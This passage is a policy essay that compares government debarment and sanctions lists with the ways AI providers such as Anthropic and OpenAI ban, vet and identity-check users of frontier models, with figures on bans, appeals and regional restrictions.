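# Excluding Bad Actors from Frontier AI Models: What Debarment and Sanctions Practice Can Teach

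## Exclusion lists and access to frontier models

An exclusion list names people or organisations that its users refuse to serve or are legally forbidden to serve. Governments and development banks have kept such lists for decades. The US Treasury publishes a list of people and companies that Americans may not do business with, and the World Bank publishes one of firms that may not take contracts on projects it finances. The same idea now comes up for artificial intelligence. If someone uses a powerful AI model to attack a power grid, should AI companies, or the governments that regulate them, add that person to a list of people to be refused service?

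Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. It treats misuse as a problem of access, to be addressed by keeping bad actors from getting enough of a dangerous capability to do severe damage. An exclusion list is one way to do that.

This section mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The term has no single agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies signed around a 2024 summit in Seoul, use a relative test, under which a frontier model performs a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*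 (2026) also uses a relative test, treating frontier AI as the part of general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art. Other writers reserve the word for models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Under the relative test the frontier keeps moving, so a model that called for careful control over which customers could use it last year may be an ordinary product now.

### Routes to a model

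People reach frontier models by several routes, and who could turn them away depends on the route. Most use a consumer app, a chatbot that the developer runs on a website or phone. Programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive its answers. In both cases, the requests go through an account that the developer can close.

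When a developer offers a model through a cloud platform, a second company is involved in providing access. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Claude Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, in two ways when it came out in June 2026 (AWS, 2026). Customers could use Amazon's own service, which keeps their data within Amazon's infrastructure, or a platform that Anthropic operates and Amazon bills for. Anthropic placed the next version, Fable 5.1, in a category of models whose access policies apply wherever anyone offers them, according to AWS (2026). Such policies still depend on at least one of the companies involved knowing who the customer is.

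That gets harder with products built on top of a model. Outlook Respawn's *Claude Fable 5 Brings Mythos AI to Public Users* lists the programming tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor among the places where Fable 5 was available. The model's developer may not know who is using such a tool, because the user may be the toolmaker's customer. The same problem arises with account resellers, which sell access to a model through accounts they control, sometimes without the provider's consent. Any of these intermediaries could refuse a buyer, but a reseller already breaking the provider's terms has little reason to.

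No one controls who uses an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) also distinguishes hosted models from open ones. A developer that hosts its model can update its filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down, but it can do none of this once the weights are public.

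Open-weight models limit what any exclusion list can achieve. Zhang cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that they trail the closed frontier by six months to a year. On that estimate, someone refused by every provider would lose only the newest capabilities. Tse and colleagues point out, however, that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. An abuser without the hardware has to rent it, and the rental company could refuse.

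### Debarment and sanctions

The exclusion lists that governments and development banks already keep belong to two families, debarment and sanctions.

Debarment is a formal decision that bars a person or firm from public contracts or funding for a set time. It protects the buyer from unreliable suppliers, such as a firm that paid bribes to win an earlier contract. US government purchasing follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), whose *Debarment, Suspension, and Ineligibility* allows agencies to debar only for the government's protection "and not for purposes of punishment". A debarred firm can still sell to private customers, and its existing government contracts may continue unless the head of the agency decides otherwise. Suspension is a temporary exclusion that agencies use while an investigation or case is pending.

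The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers US sanctions. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), sanctions most commonly cut targets off from the US financial system and from transactions with US persons, in the hope of changing the targets' behaviour. A person can be listed for their conduct, such as drug trafficking, or for their status, such as being an official of a certain government or a close relative of someone already listed. All US citizens and permanent residents must comply wherever they live, as must everyone inside the country and American companies, including their foreign branches. A bank that holds a listed person's money must freeze it and tell OFAC within ten business days.

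An AI provider's ban on an abuser is closer to sanctions than to debarment in both form and purpose. The provider is a seller refusing a customer. A debarring agency protects itself, whereas a provider that bans a hacker mostly protects others, such as a hospital whose network the hacker was probing.

Debarment is a closer procedural match than sanctions for bans on model access. Sanctions serve foreign policy and can be based on status alone. A debarring official considers what a particular firm did, how serious it was and what the firm has since done to correct it, and the resulting exclusion normally has an end date. A ban for misusing a model requires much the same judgement. But debarment procedure is designed for suppliers with a name, an address and a wish to keep their government business, while the holder of an abusive account may have given only an email address.

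### The main lists

The US government uses the System for Award Management (SAM.gov) to record the exclusions its agencies impose. Under the eCFR's *System for Award Management (SAM.gov) Exclusions*, each public record gives the excluded party's name and address, the cause and scope of the action, any end date, and whom to contact about it.

OFAC's main list is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List. It includes thousands of people and organisations, along with some of their ships and aircraft, and US persons generally may not deal with anyone on it.

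Exporters need a licence to send specified goods, software or technology to foreign parties on the Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. According to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016), BIS first published the list in 1997 to flag parties that might divert exports to weapons programmes, and later widened the grounds for listing to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

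The World Bank keeps a list of firms and individuals barred from contracts it finances and states how long each is barred. It imposes its own sanctions through an administrative process that lets the accused respond to the allegations.

These lists differ in force more than the word "blacklist" suggests. An American company may still deal with a party on the Entity List, though BIS advises it to treat any such transaction as a warning sign. The listing adds a licence requirement that varies from entry to entry, and BIS most commonly starts from a presumption that it will refuse the licence. The Entity List also contains no US persons, so a hacker in Ohio could not be added to it, however good the evidence.

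### The five working parts of a list

Whatever its purpose, an exclusion list needs five things in order to work.

1. Somebody has to decide that a name belongs on it. For the Entity List this is a committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy.
2. The people who use the list need a way to match their customers to the names on it. Names recur, change and get transliterated from other alphabets, so users screen: they compare customers with the list and decide which resemblances are real. The US government's free search tool, the *Consolidated Screening List*, returns a score for near matches. Ownership complicates matching further, and OFAC's 50 percent rule treats a company that listed parties own half or more of as if it were listed itself.
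3. Those who would otherwise serve the listed party have to refuse. A federal contracting officer must check SAM.gov after opening the bids and again immediately before awarding the contract.
4. Other organisations need to learn of the decision, or the excluded party simply goes next door. A debarment by one US agency normally holds throughout the executive branch. Since July 2011 the World Bank and four other development banks have enforced one another's debarments, an arrangement called cross-debarment.
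5. There has to be a way off the list, or delisting, whether by expiry, petition or court order. OFAC removes names when, for instance, the person has changed their behaviour or died, or the basis for the sanction no longer exists.

Exclusion lists differ in who makes and enforces the decisions. With sanctions, the Treasury decides whom to add and remove, and private firms check for matches and refuse them at their own expense. With debarment, the government makes the decision and acts on it as the customer. A provider that bans an abusive account on its own initiative has to make the decision, recognise the person if they come back, and hear any appeal, and its decision does not bind other providers.

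### Exclusion and vetted access

Vetted access is the reverse arrangement, in which the provider serves only customers it has approved. Anthropic uses both approaches with one underlying model, which it offers as two products (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Organisations that want Mythos for security work or biomedical research must apply through a verification programme.

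An exclusion list admits anyone the provider has no reason to shut out, while vetted access admits only people who have shown who they are and what they want the model for. Exclusion lists place little burden on honest customers, most of whom never notice them. But they can only block people who have already given the provider a reason, and a banned user who returns under a new name looks like any other newcomer. Vetting handles new names better because a new name has no approval, but it requires every legitimate user to apply, including students and small security firms with few credentials.

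A provider can combine vetting with exclusion. Shah and colleagues propose limiting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups and uses, and also suggest restricting users who often trigger the safety monitors. Approved customers can still misbehave, so even a vetted programme needs a way to remove them.

### A list kept by providers or by the state

Whether debarment and sanctions practice can carry over to AI is really two questions, because there are two candidates for keeping the list.

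AI providers could keep an exclusion list themselves, separately or together, and refuse service under their own terms. They see the misuse because the requests run through their systems, and they would not need to wait for a new law. A joint list is harder to set up than a private one. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) warns that US antitrust law may restrict information-sharing between competing companies.

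The state could instead keep the list and require every provider in its jurisdiction to apply it. This would bind providers that would rather keep the customer, but officials would depend on companies for most of the evidence behind each listing. Governments have already intervened in who gets access to particular models. Constantin (2026), in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, reported that in June the US Commerce Secretary let Anthropic serve Mythos 5 to approved defenders while a government order still restricted Fable 5.

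Egan and Heim's paper was an early proposal for companies and the state to share the work. It concerned compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. At the time, US export controls restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use the same chips through American cloud services. Egan and Heim did not want a blanket ban on such rentals because, they argued, a cloud company can cut off a customer at any stage, whereas a seller cannot take back an exported chip. Similarly, a developer can cut off a user's access to a hosted model but cannot take back open weights once they are released.

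Their remedy was know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks have long had to make. Microsoft had already called for something similar in AI. Cloud companies would check any customer whose total compute use approached a threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4, at the time one of the most advanced models. Because they bill by the chip-hour, they could measure this without looking at a customer's data. They would identify the customer and, for a company, its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. They would report high-risk cases to the government, which could then require them to deny access. Appearing on the SDN List or the Entity List would count as a sign of high risk.

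Egan and Heim drew both a model and warnings from banking. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Customers split up their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try the same with large computing projects. They also cited an estimate that fighting financial crime cost U.S. financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022.

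Egan and Heim thought their own scheme would be light by comparison, because only a handful of customers would come near the threshold. The number was small because the scheme was aimed at people building frontier models and explicitly excluded the compute used to run finished ones. A person who misuses a finished model through an app or an API uses a minute fraction of the threshold amount, so checks at that level would never have identified them.

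## How AI providers ban and vet users today

Excluding people who misuse a chatbot or an API therefore falls to the companies that run the models, which already do it on a large scale. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), while the SDN List names only thousands of people and organisations. The comparison is loose, since one person can open many accounts and losing access to a chatbot does far less harm than losing a bank account.

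### Terms and grounds

A provider's power to exclude users comes from a contract. Anyone who signs up for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, agrees to Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which include an acceptable use policy. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a similar arrangement. Under its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, people who break or circumvent OpenAI's rules may lose access to its systems.

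Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits anything to its models, including people who reach Claude through a cloud platform, an authorised reseller or another company's product. It forbids malware, weapons design, fraud, sexual material involving children and attacks on power grids. It also forbids erotic chats, unauthorised resale of access, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs.

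These grounds are so broad that provider bans would be hard to turn into a shared exclusion list. A list of everyone Anthropic has banned could include both a ransomware gang and someone who repeatedly asked for erotica. A provider with looser rules on sexual content would have no reason to exclude the person who asked for erotica.

Anthropic revises its usage policy every year, partly in response to the abuse it finds. Before Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), it had caught state-run media, official propaganda offices and private companies using Claude to run large numbers of fake accounts and fake news sites. The old policy already banned this, but the relevant rules were spread across several sections, so Anthropic combined them into one on deceptive campaigns. The new version, which took effect on 12 November 2026, also bans sustained and needless cruelty toward Anthropic's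 models.

Anthropic's Usage Policy applies a ban to a person. It forbids a banned user from returning through a new account or someone else's, and it forbids other customers from giving that user access. But Anthropic carries out a ban by closing an account, and it can't enforce the rule against returning unless it knows who was behind that account.

### Detection

The 2026 total works out at about 63,000 closed accounts a day, so most detection has to be automatic. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material, because Anthropic breaks down its figures by detection method. Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with the fingerprints of known illegal images. For images that nobody has catalogued, Anthropic uses a classifier, a machine-learning model trained to recognise a category of content. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National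 Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects them. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from the classifier.

There is no such catalogue for hacking. A question about a flaw in a hospital's software may look the same whether it comes from an intruder or from the hospital's security contractor, so a detector has to use context to tell them apart. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, Anthropic also relies on people to report abuse, at least for the services that fall under the Act.

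Human investigators take up some cases and try to identify the group behind them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The company's investigators use the internal label "Generative Threat Groups" for actors they have observed abusing AI. They also try to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm a group did with AI than it would have done without it. They look for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

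These investigations describe an actor, its conduct and the harm, so their findings are much closer to a sanctions list entry than an ordinary account closure is. But Anthropic chooses its own label for the actor, and if it does not know the names of the people behind it, another company could not check its customers against the label.

It is not entirely clear how sure Anthropic must be before it acts against a user. On its transparency page, Anthropic writes that it may act if it learns that a user has violated a policy. Under its Usage Policy, it needs only to suspect a violation. It can then warn the user, slow down or limit their access, suspend it, or end it.

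### Notice and appeal

Some users get a warning before they lose access. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across the whole account reach certain thresholds, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. One business account may carry requests from thousands of people, so a single bad request is weak evidence against the business. Anthropic says it bans accounts for repeated violations of its Usage Policy, for being opened from an unsupported location, and for breaches of its terms of service.

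A ban notice can give the user little explanation. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) quotes a letter that a user in Georgia published. Anthropic's security team wrote to him that automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" associated with his account that violated the Usage Policy, that staff had reviewed the signals, and that Anthropic had revoked his access. The team did not tell him which part of the policy he had broken.

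That gives a user little to respond to. A user accused of building a phishing site could show a contract in which a client ordered a security test, but one told only of "signals" has to guess what to rebut. Providers have a reason to be brief, though, since abusers would learn from a detailed notice what sets off the detectors.

A banned user can appeal by logging in to the closed account and filling in a form. Anthropic's Safeguards Team, which also enforces the policy, reviews the appeal. Anthropic has warned that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch and an increase in email. Banned users can delete their accounts and export their data, although Anthropic may restrict what they can retrieve, depending on the violation.

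Anthropic may also pause a whole organisation if it sees unusual activity there, which cuts off members whose own accounts are in good standing. Those members can ask for a review when they log in.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives the earliest half-yearly totals, for July to December 2024. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) covers the next six months, and Anthropic has since published figures for two more periods. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded counts.

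| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and appeals rose nearly as fast. Reversals rose about twenty-five-fold, so the share of appealed bans that Anthropic reversed went from roughly one in thirty to more than one in ten.

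The totals alone don't show what caused that change. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The mix of banned accounts may also have changed, for example through mass-created fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also broadened its description of its enforcement, which had covered only Usage Policy violations, to include breaches of its terms of service and regional rules. But it was already using the broader description for the late 2025 figures, before the jump.

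In late 2025, Anthropic reversed about 3.3 percent of appealed bans. The campaign No AI Lockout cites this figure and asks that every appeal get a real review and a real reason. The low rate is consistent with the campaign's suspicion that reviewers barely look at appeals, but it is equally consistent with Anthropic having been right about nearly all of the appealed bans.

Neither ratio is an error rate. The share of bans that people appeal depends on whether they think an appeal is worth the effort. A spammer with two hundred accounts may open another one instead, and so may an innocent user on a free plan with nothing worth recovering. Guilty users may also appeal, since they lose nothing by filling in the form.

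The share of appeals that succeed leaves out everyone who never appealed and counts a mistake only when Anthropic agrees it made one. There may also be a timing problem, because staff can decide a June appeal in July.

The share of bans that were wrong could fall anywhere in a wide range. If the 42,000 reversals were Anthropic's only mistakes in the first half of 2026, it wrongly banned about 0.4 percent of the accounts it closed. If it was wrong just as often about people who did not appeal, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. Both figures assume that reviewers decided every appeal correctly. Finding the true rate would require a fresh review of a random sample of closed accounts, including those whose owners did not appeal.

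### Exclusion by place and ownership

Anthropic also refuses people who have not misused anything. It publishes a list of the countries where it offers Claude, and people in unlisted countries, such as Russia and China, may not use it. This restriction applies by location, so Anthropic doesn't need a list of names to enforce it.

Companies got around the restriction through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended the rule to organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any entity that such companies own more than 50 percent of, directly or indirectly.

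Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rule. Authorities in countries like China can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a subsidiary abroad may be unable to resist pressure on its parent. Companies under such control could also distill Claude to advance their own AI development. Both reasons concern what a customer might do or be forced to do later, so the rule doesn't require evidence that a company has misused anything.

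Anthropic's ownership test resembles OFAC's 50 percent rule but differs in two ways. OFAC's rule applies at exactly half, so it treats a joint venture split evenly between a listed party and an unlisted one as listed. Anthropic's numerical test requires more than half, although Anthropic could still refuse an evenly split venture if it judged that the partner from an unsupported region controlled it. The bigger difference is that OFAC's rule depends on whether the Treasury has individually listed the owners, while Anthropic's test depends on the owners' country and so reaches companies that no government has accused of anything.

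In November 2026, many Russian news outlets and Telegram channels reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. In *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), the independent Russian news organisation Meduza traced the story to a policy update due on 12 November and found that its regional rules were identical to those in the May version. The rules already excluded people located in an unsupported country, companies registered there and their employees wherever they worked, and companies in which people or organisations from unsupported regions held a controlling stake.

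Under these rules, a Russian who moves to Georgia can use Claude if they take a job with a Georgian company, but not if they keep working remotely for a Moscow company.

Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who specialises in the AI industry, told reporters in 2025 that no major US AI company had previously imposed a formal, public ban like Anthropic's on Chinese-owned entities, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. Anthropic later called itself the only frontier company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled firms, including subsidiaries incorporated outside China, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

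A rule that only one provider applies has a limited effect. If Anthropic refuses a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore and another frontier provider accepts it, the subsidiary loses access to Anthropic's models but can still use frontier models.

### Identity checks

A provider has to know where people are to exclude them by place. Internet addresses are a weak clue, because a virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Moscow appear to be in Berlin. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic therefore looks at other signs, such as the time zone on a user's computer. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also asked some users to prove who they are.

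Anthropic uses identity checks to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations, according to its help page as preserved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. In April the company said the checks were limited to a few use cases. A new privacy policy, effective 8 July, then allowed it to request government identification and biometric data from users of its consumer plans, but not from business subscribers. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not explain when it would ask.

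Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic withdrew the two models in June after a US order to suspend foreign nationals' access. Techzine suggested that Anthropic might want the checks in order to bring the models back. The order may have encouraged wider use of the checks, but it cannot have been the original reason for them, because Anthropic began them two months before the order.

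Accessing Claude from an unsupported region or reselling access without authorisation can prompt an identity check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Through Persona, an outside verification service, the user selects the region that issued their identity document, uploads a photograph of it and completes a facial scan.

In October 2026, people with Russian passports began to complain on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had banned them immediately after this check. One said he lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available, on a four-year visa and used Claude for work. He said Anthropic blocked him as soon as he uploaded his passport, two days after charging him for his subscription. Russians in Georgia and Armenia described much the same experience, and one user said that an appeal had not restored his account.

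Holders of Chinese passports reported mixed results. One said they were approved on 31 October and reviewed again on 12 November, after which their account was closed. Others said they kept using Claude after a check.

These accounts come from users, and Anthropic had not commented by 29 October, when Meduza published its report. By 12 November, Anthropic had not said how many checks it had run or accounts it had closed. Its regional policy does not mention nationality or citizenship. The posts therefore show that a number of people lost access shortly after showing a Russian passport, but not that the passport was the reason.

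There are other possible explanations. Anthropic may ask for documents mainly when it already suspects a user of being in an unsupported region, in which case it would have banned many of those it checked whatever they uploaded. Some may have worked for Russian companies, which would have made them ineligible even in a supported country such as New Zealand. People who passed the check also had little reason to post about it. The Chinese cases suggest that Anthropic has no automatic rule against all passports from unsupported countries, but it may treat Russian ones differently.

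Whatever the cause, a passport is poor evidence of whether someone meets Anthropic's rule, which depends on where people are and, if they have an employer, on where it is registered and who controls it. A passport shows citizenship. It can also help detect fake identities by confirming that an account belongs to a real person whose face matches the photograph, but the New Zealand visa would have been better evidence of where its holder lived.

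### Vetted access for cyber and biology work

Providers most often have to refuse legitimate requests in cybersecurity and biology, because defenders need much of the same information as attackers. Anthropic runs real-time filters that block some of these requests. Under its Usage Policy, a block does not by itself mean that the user has broken the rules. Security testers whom the filters repeatedly block can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, and the Life Sciences Verification Program serves the same purpose for biology. Both programs adjust safeguards for approved users, and each has its own eligibility criteria.

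The general policy already allows security testing only if it is lawful and the target is a system that the tester owns or operates, a system whose owner has authorised the testing, or within the scope of an authorised bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to find flaws in its products. Somebody who wants to test a client's network can therefore show the client's written permission.

Vetting users is harder in biology. A microbiologist usually has no equivalent of a security tester's permission from the client, because nobody owns the flu virus. The policy forbids work to make biological agents more lethal or transmissible, and its section on weapons has no exception for authorised research like the one for security testing. Providers would presumably have to rely more on a laboratory's affiliation and safety record.

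Verified users face looser filters but must follow the same usage policy. An approved tester who breaks into a stranger's network still violates that policy and can lose access like anyone else. Anthropic may, however, sign contracts with some government customers that change the restrictions on use themselves, if it judges the contract terms and safeguards adequate to prevent the harms that the policy addresses.

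OpenAI has its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it extended to GPT-5.5 in May 2026. In *OpenAI 2026-05-07 announcement digest*, the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) interpreted the specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber as the first time OpenAI had set separate rules for a particular field, and expected law and medicine to follow.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported that from 20 November 2026, any service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models needs the company's review and approval. The requirement covers model routers and AI gateways, which forward customers' requests to models that other companies run. An app does not need approval just for using a model in its own features.

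Approved services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the change, adds that a user banned from one approved service must not be able to move to another. These rules would leave much of the work of excluding people to the approved services, which could do it only if they knew who their customers were.

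Some resellers have built their business on not knowing who their customers are. Huxiu's main example is b.ai, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, which has more than two million users and lets them log in through a blockchain and pay anonymously. Huxiu expects b.ai either to change its business model drastically or to stop selling access to GPT.

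## Grounds, proof and length of exclusion in debarment

The user in Georgia whose account Anthropic closed learned only that the company had detected "signals" of a violation. By contrast, a US agency that wants to debar a contractor must state its grounds, prove the facts to a set standard, consider whether the firm is still untrustworthy, and give the exclusion an end date.

### Causes for debarment in the United States

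Two nearly identical texts govern US debarment. *Subpart 9.4* (2026) is the codified version in the Federal Acquisition Regulation. *FAR Overhaul* is a plainer rewrite, part of a project that began in 2025. Virtually all agencies have adopted the project's rewritten texts ahead of formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. Military buyers began using the debarment rewrite on 17 February 2026 under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026). The rewrite keeps the old section numbers and mostly changes only the wording of the causes for debarment, though it raises the threshold for unpaid federal taxes from $10,000 to $15,000. The government proposed making it permanent on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October.

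The most straightforward cause for debarment is a conviction or civil judgment for fraud in winning or performing a public contract, for bid-rigging, or for an offence such as theft, bribery, forgery or tax evasion. Any other offence qualifies if it shows a lack of business honesty that seriously and directly affects the firm's fitness as a contractor. A no-contest plea counts as a conviction, and so does a deferred prosecution, in which prosecutors hold off on the charges if the firm meets certain conditions. A deal made without a court counts only if the firm admitted guilt.

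An agency can also debar a firm that no court has found against. It must then establish the cause by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the facts are more likely true than not. This standard is much lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Causes that can be established this way include wilful failure to perform a government contract, unpaid taxes, and a manager's knowing failure to report fraud or a significant overpayment on a contract.

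An agency can also debar a contractor for conduct that the rules do not name, if it is serious or compelling enough to cast doubt on the contractor's present responsibility. The preponderance standard applies here too.

### Present responsibility and mitigating factors

The central test in US debarment is "present responsibility", which means, roughly, that the government can trust the firm with public money now. A firm that paid bribes may pass if the managers from that time have left, while a firm that still denies less serious misconduct may fail.

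An agency's suspending and debarring official applies the test. Once the agency has established a cause for debarment, the burden shifts to the contractor to show that it is responsible today and that debarment is unnecessary. The official may decide against debarment even when a cause exists.

*Subpart 9.4* lists seventeen factors for the official to consider. A few concern the period before the misconduct, such as whether the firm had effective internal controls. Most concern what the firm did afterwards, including whether it told the government promptly, investigated, shared the results, disciplined the people responsible, paid what it owed and changed its procedures. A history of similar conduct counts against the firm, as does wrongdoing that was pervasive or that its leaders tolerated. No factor is decisive by itself, so a firm with a good compliance programme can still be debarred.

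Debarment from grants and loans follows different procedures from debarment from federal contracts. A January 2025 rule, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), brought the two closer together.

### Whose conduct counts

Companies act through people, so the rules sometimes let an official attribute one party's misconduct to another, which lawyers call imputing it. An official may impute an employee's misconduct to the firm if it occurred in connection with the employee's duties, or if the firm knew of it, approved it or acquiesced in it. If the firm accepted the benefits of the misconduct, that is evidence that it knew, approved or acquiesced.

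An official may also impute a firm's conduct to any director, shareholder or employee who took part in it, knew of it, or had reason to know. Officials can hold partners in a joint venture responsible for one another's conduct on similar terms.

A debarment covers all of a company's divisions unless the official limits it. It covers affiliates, meaning businesses under common control, only if the official names each one and gives it a chance to respond.

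### Suspension, length and administrative agreements

An agency that can't wait for a full decision can suspend the contractor. Suspension requires only "adequate evidence", and an indictment is enough. Without an indictment, the official considers how much information there is, how credible it is and whether anything corroborates the main allegations. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that a suspension takes effect immediately and the contractor responds afterwards. The suspension ends if legal proceedings do not begin within twelve months, unless a prosecutor asks for a six-month extension.

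A formal proposal to debar also bars the firm from new contracts until an official decides the case, so the firm can lose months of government business in the meantime.

Debarment should generally last no more than three years, and the debarring official takes any time under suspension into account. Violations of the drug-free workplace rules can bring up to five years, and a false certification about arms-control treaties brings at least two. An agency may extend a debarment to protect the government, but not solely because of the facts behind the original debarment. It may also shorten one, for example if a court overturns the conviction or the company genuinely changes ownership.

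Instead of debarring a firm, an official can sign an administrative agreement with it. The firm keeps its eligibility and typically accepts conditions such as an outside monitor, staff training and regular reports. The agency posts the agreement in a government database, so other buyers can see it. A firm can also settle by accepting a voluntary exclusion, which bars it from contracts across the government for an agreed period.

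### How often US agencies exclude contractors

The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee coordinates cases among agencies and reports to Congress. In fiscal year 2020, agencies issued 415 suspensions, 1,317 proposed debarments and 1,256 debarments, according to the law firm Bradley (2022). The total, 2,988 actions, equals the number of accounts Anthropic closes in a little over an hour at its 2026 rate.

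The committee's report for fiscal year 2023 showed 3 percent more actions than the year before. Officials relied mainly on referrals and seldom declined them. The number of referrals they declined equaled 2.8 percent of the number of actions they took.

These figures overstate the number of contractors affected. The committee reports suspensions, proposals and debarments separately, as Jenner & Block's *Suspension and Debarment* points out, so a firm that went through all three in one year appears three times.

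The committee's reports often come out late, so lawyers at Jenner & Block make their own count from SAM.gov. *Suspension And Debarment*, by one of those lawyers (Robbins, 2025), reports 258 exclusions at a selection of major agencies in fiscal year 2025, down from 415 the year before and the lowest figure in ten years. Small American firms were excluded far more often than large ones.

That decline may not have lasted. At the end of 2025, the Small Business Administration suspended nearly 7,000 borrowers in Minnesota over suspected fraud, according to PubKGroup's *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting*. That is more than twice the government-wide total of actions for 2020. Agencies can evidently suspend people in bulk, though an official probably couldn't look closely at 7,000 individual cases.

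### The World Bank

The World Bank Group can sanction firms and individuals for five practices connected with the projects it finances: fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion and obstruction. Fraud includes knowingly or recklessly misleading someone to gain a benefit, as when a bidder invents past contracts. Obstruction includes destroying evidence to impede the Bank's investigators. The Bank has no catch-all ground like the American one.

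The World Bank decides sanctions cases in two tiers. Its investigators, the Integrity Vice Presidency, bring a case to the Office of Suspension and Debarment, whose head decides whether the evidence is sufficient and recommends a sanction. The sanction takes effect unless the firm contests it, in which case the Sanctions Board considers the case afresh and makes the final decision. The test is whether the firm "more likely than not" committed the practice, which is essentially the American preponderance standard.

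The baseline sanction has long been debarment with conditional release, for a minimum of three years. After that, the firm stays excluded indefinitely unless it meets the conditions, which usually include a working compliance programme. A US debarment, by contrast, ends on a set date whether or not the firm has reformed, unless the agency finds new grounds to extend it.

The World Bank has recently made its conditions for release from debarment more demanding. Its revised compliance guidelines call for evidence that a firm's controls work in practice, according to Mondaq's *World Bank's Revised Integrity Compliance Guidelines*.

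Many firms settle with the investigators instead of contesting the case. The World Bank Group's *FY25 Sanctions System Data Companion* draws on settlements, uncontested determinations and Sanctions Board decisions. In the year to June 2025, complaints rose, the number of sanctions held steady and the Bank remained active in settling cases, according to Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026). The law firm also noted a stronger focus on rehabilitation under revised sanctioning guidelines.

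### The European Union and the United Kingdom

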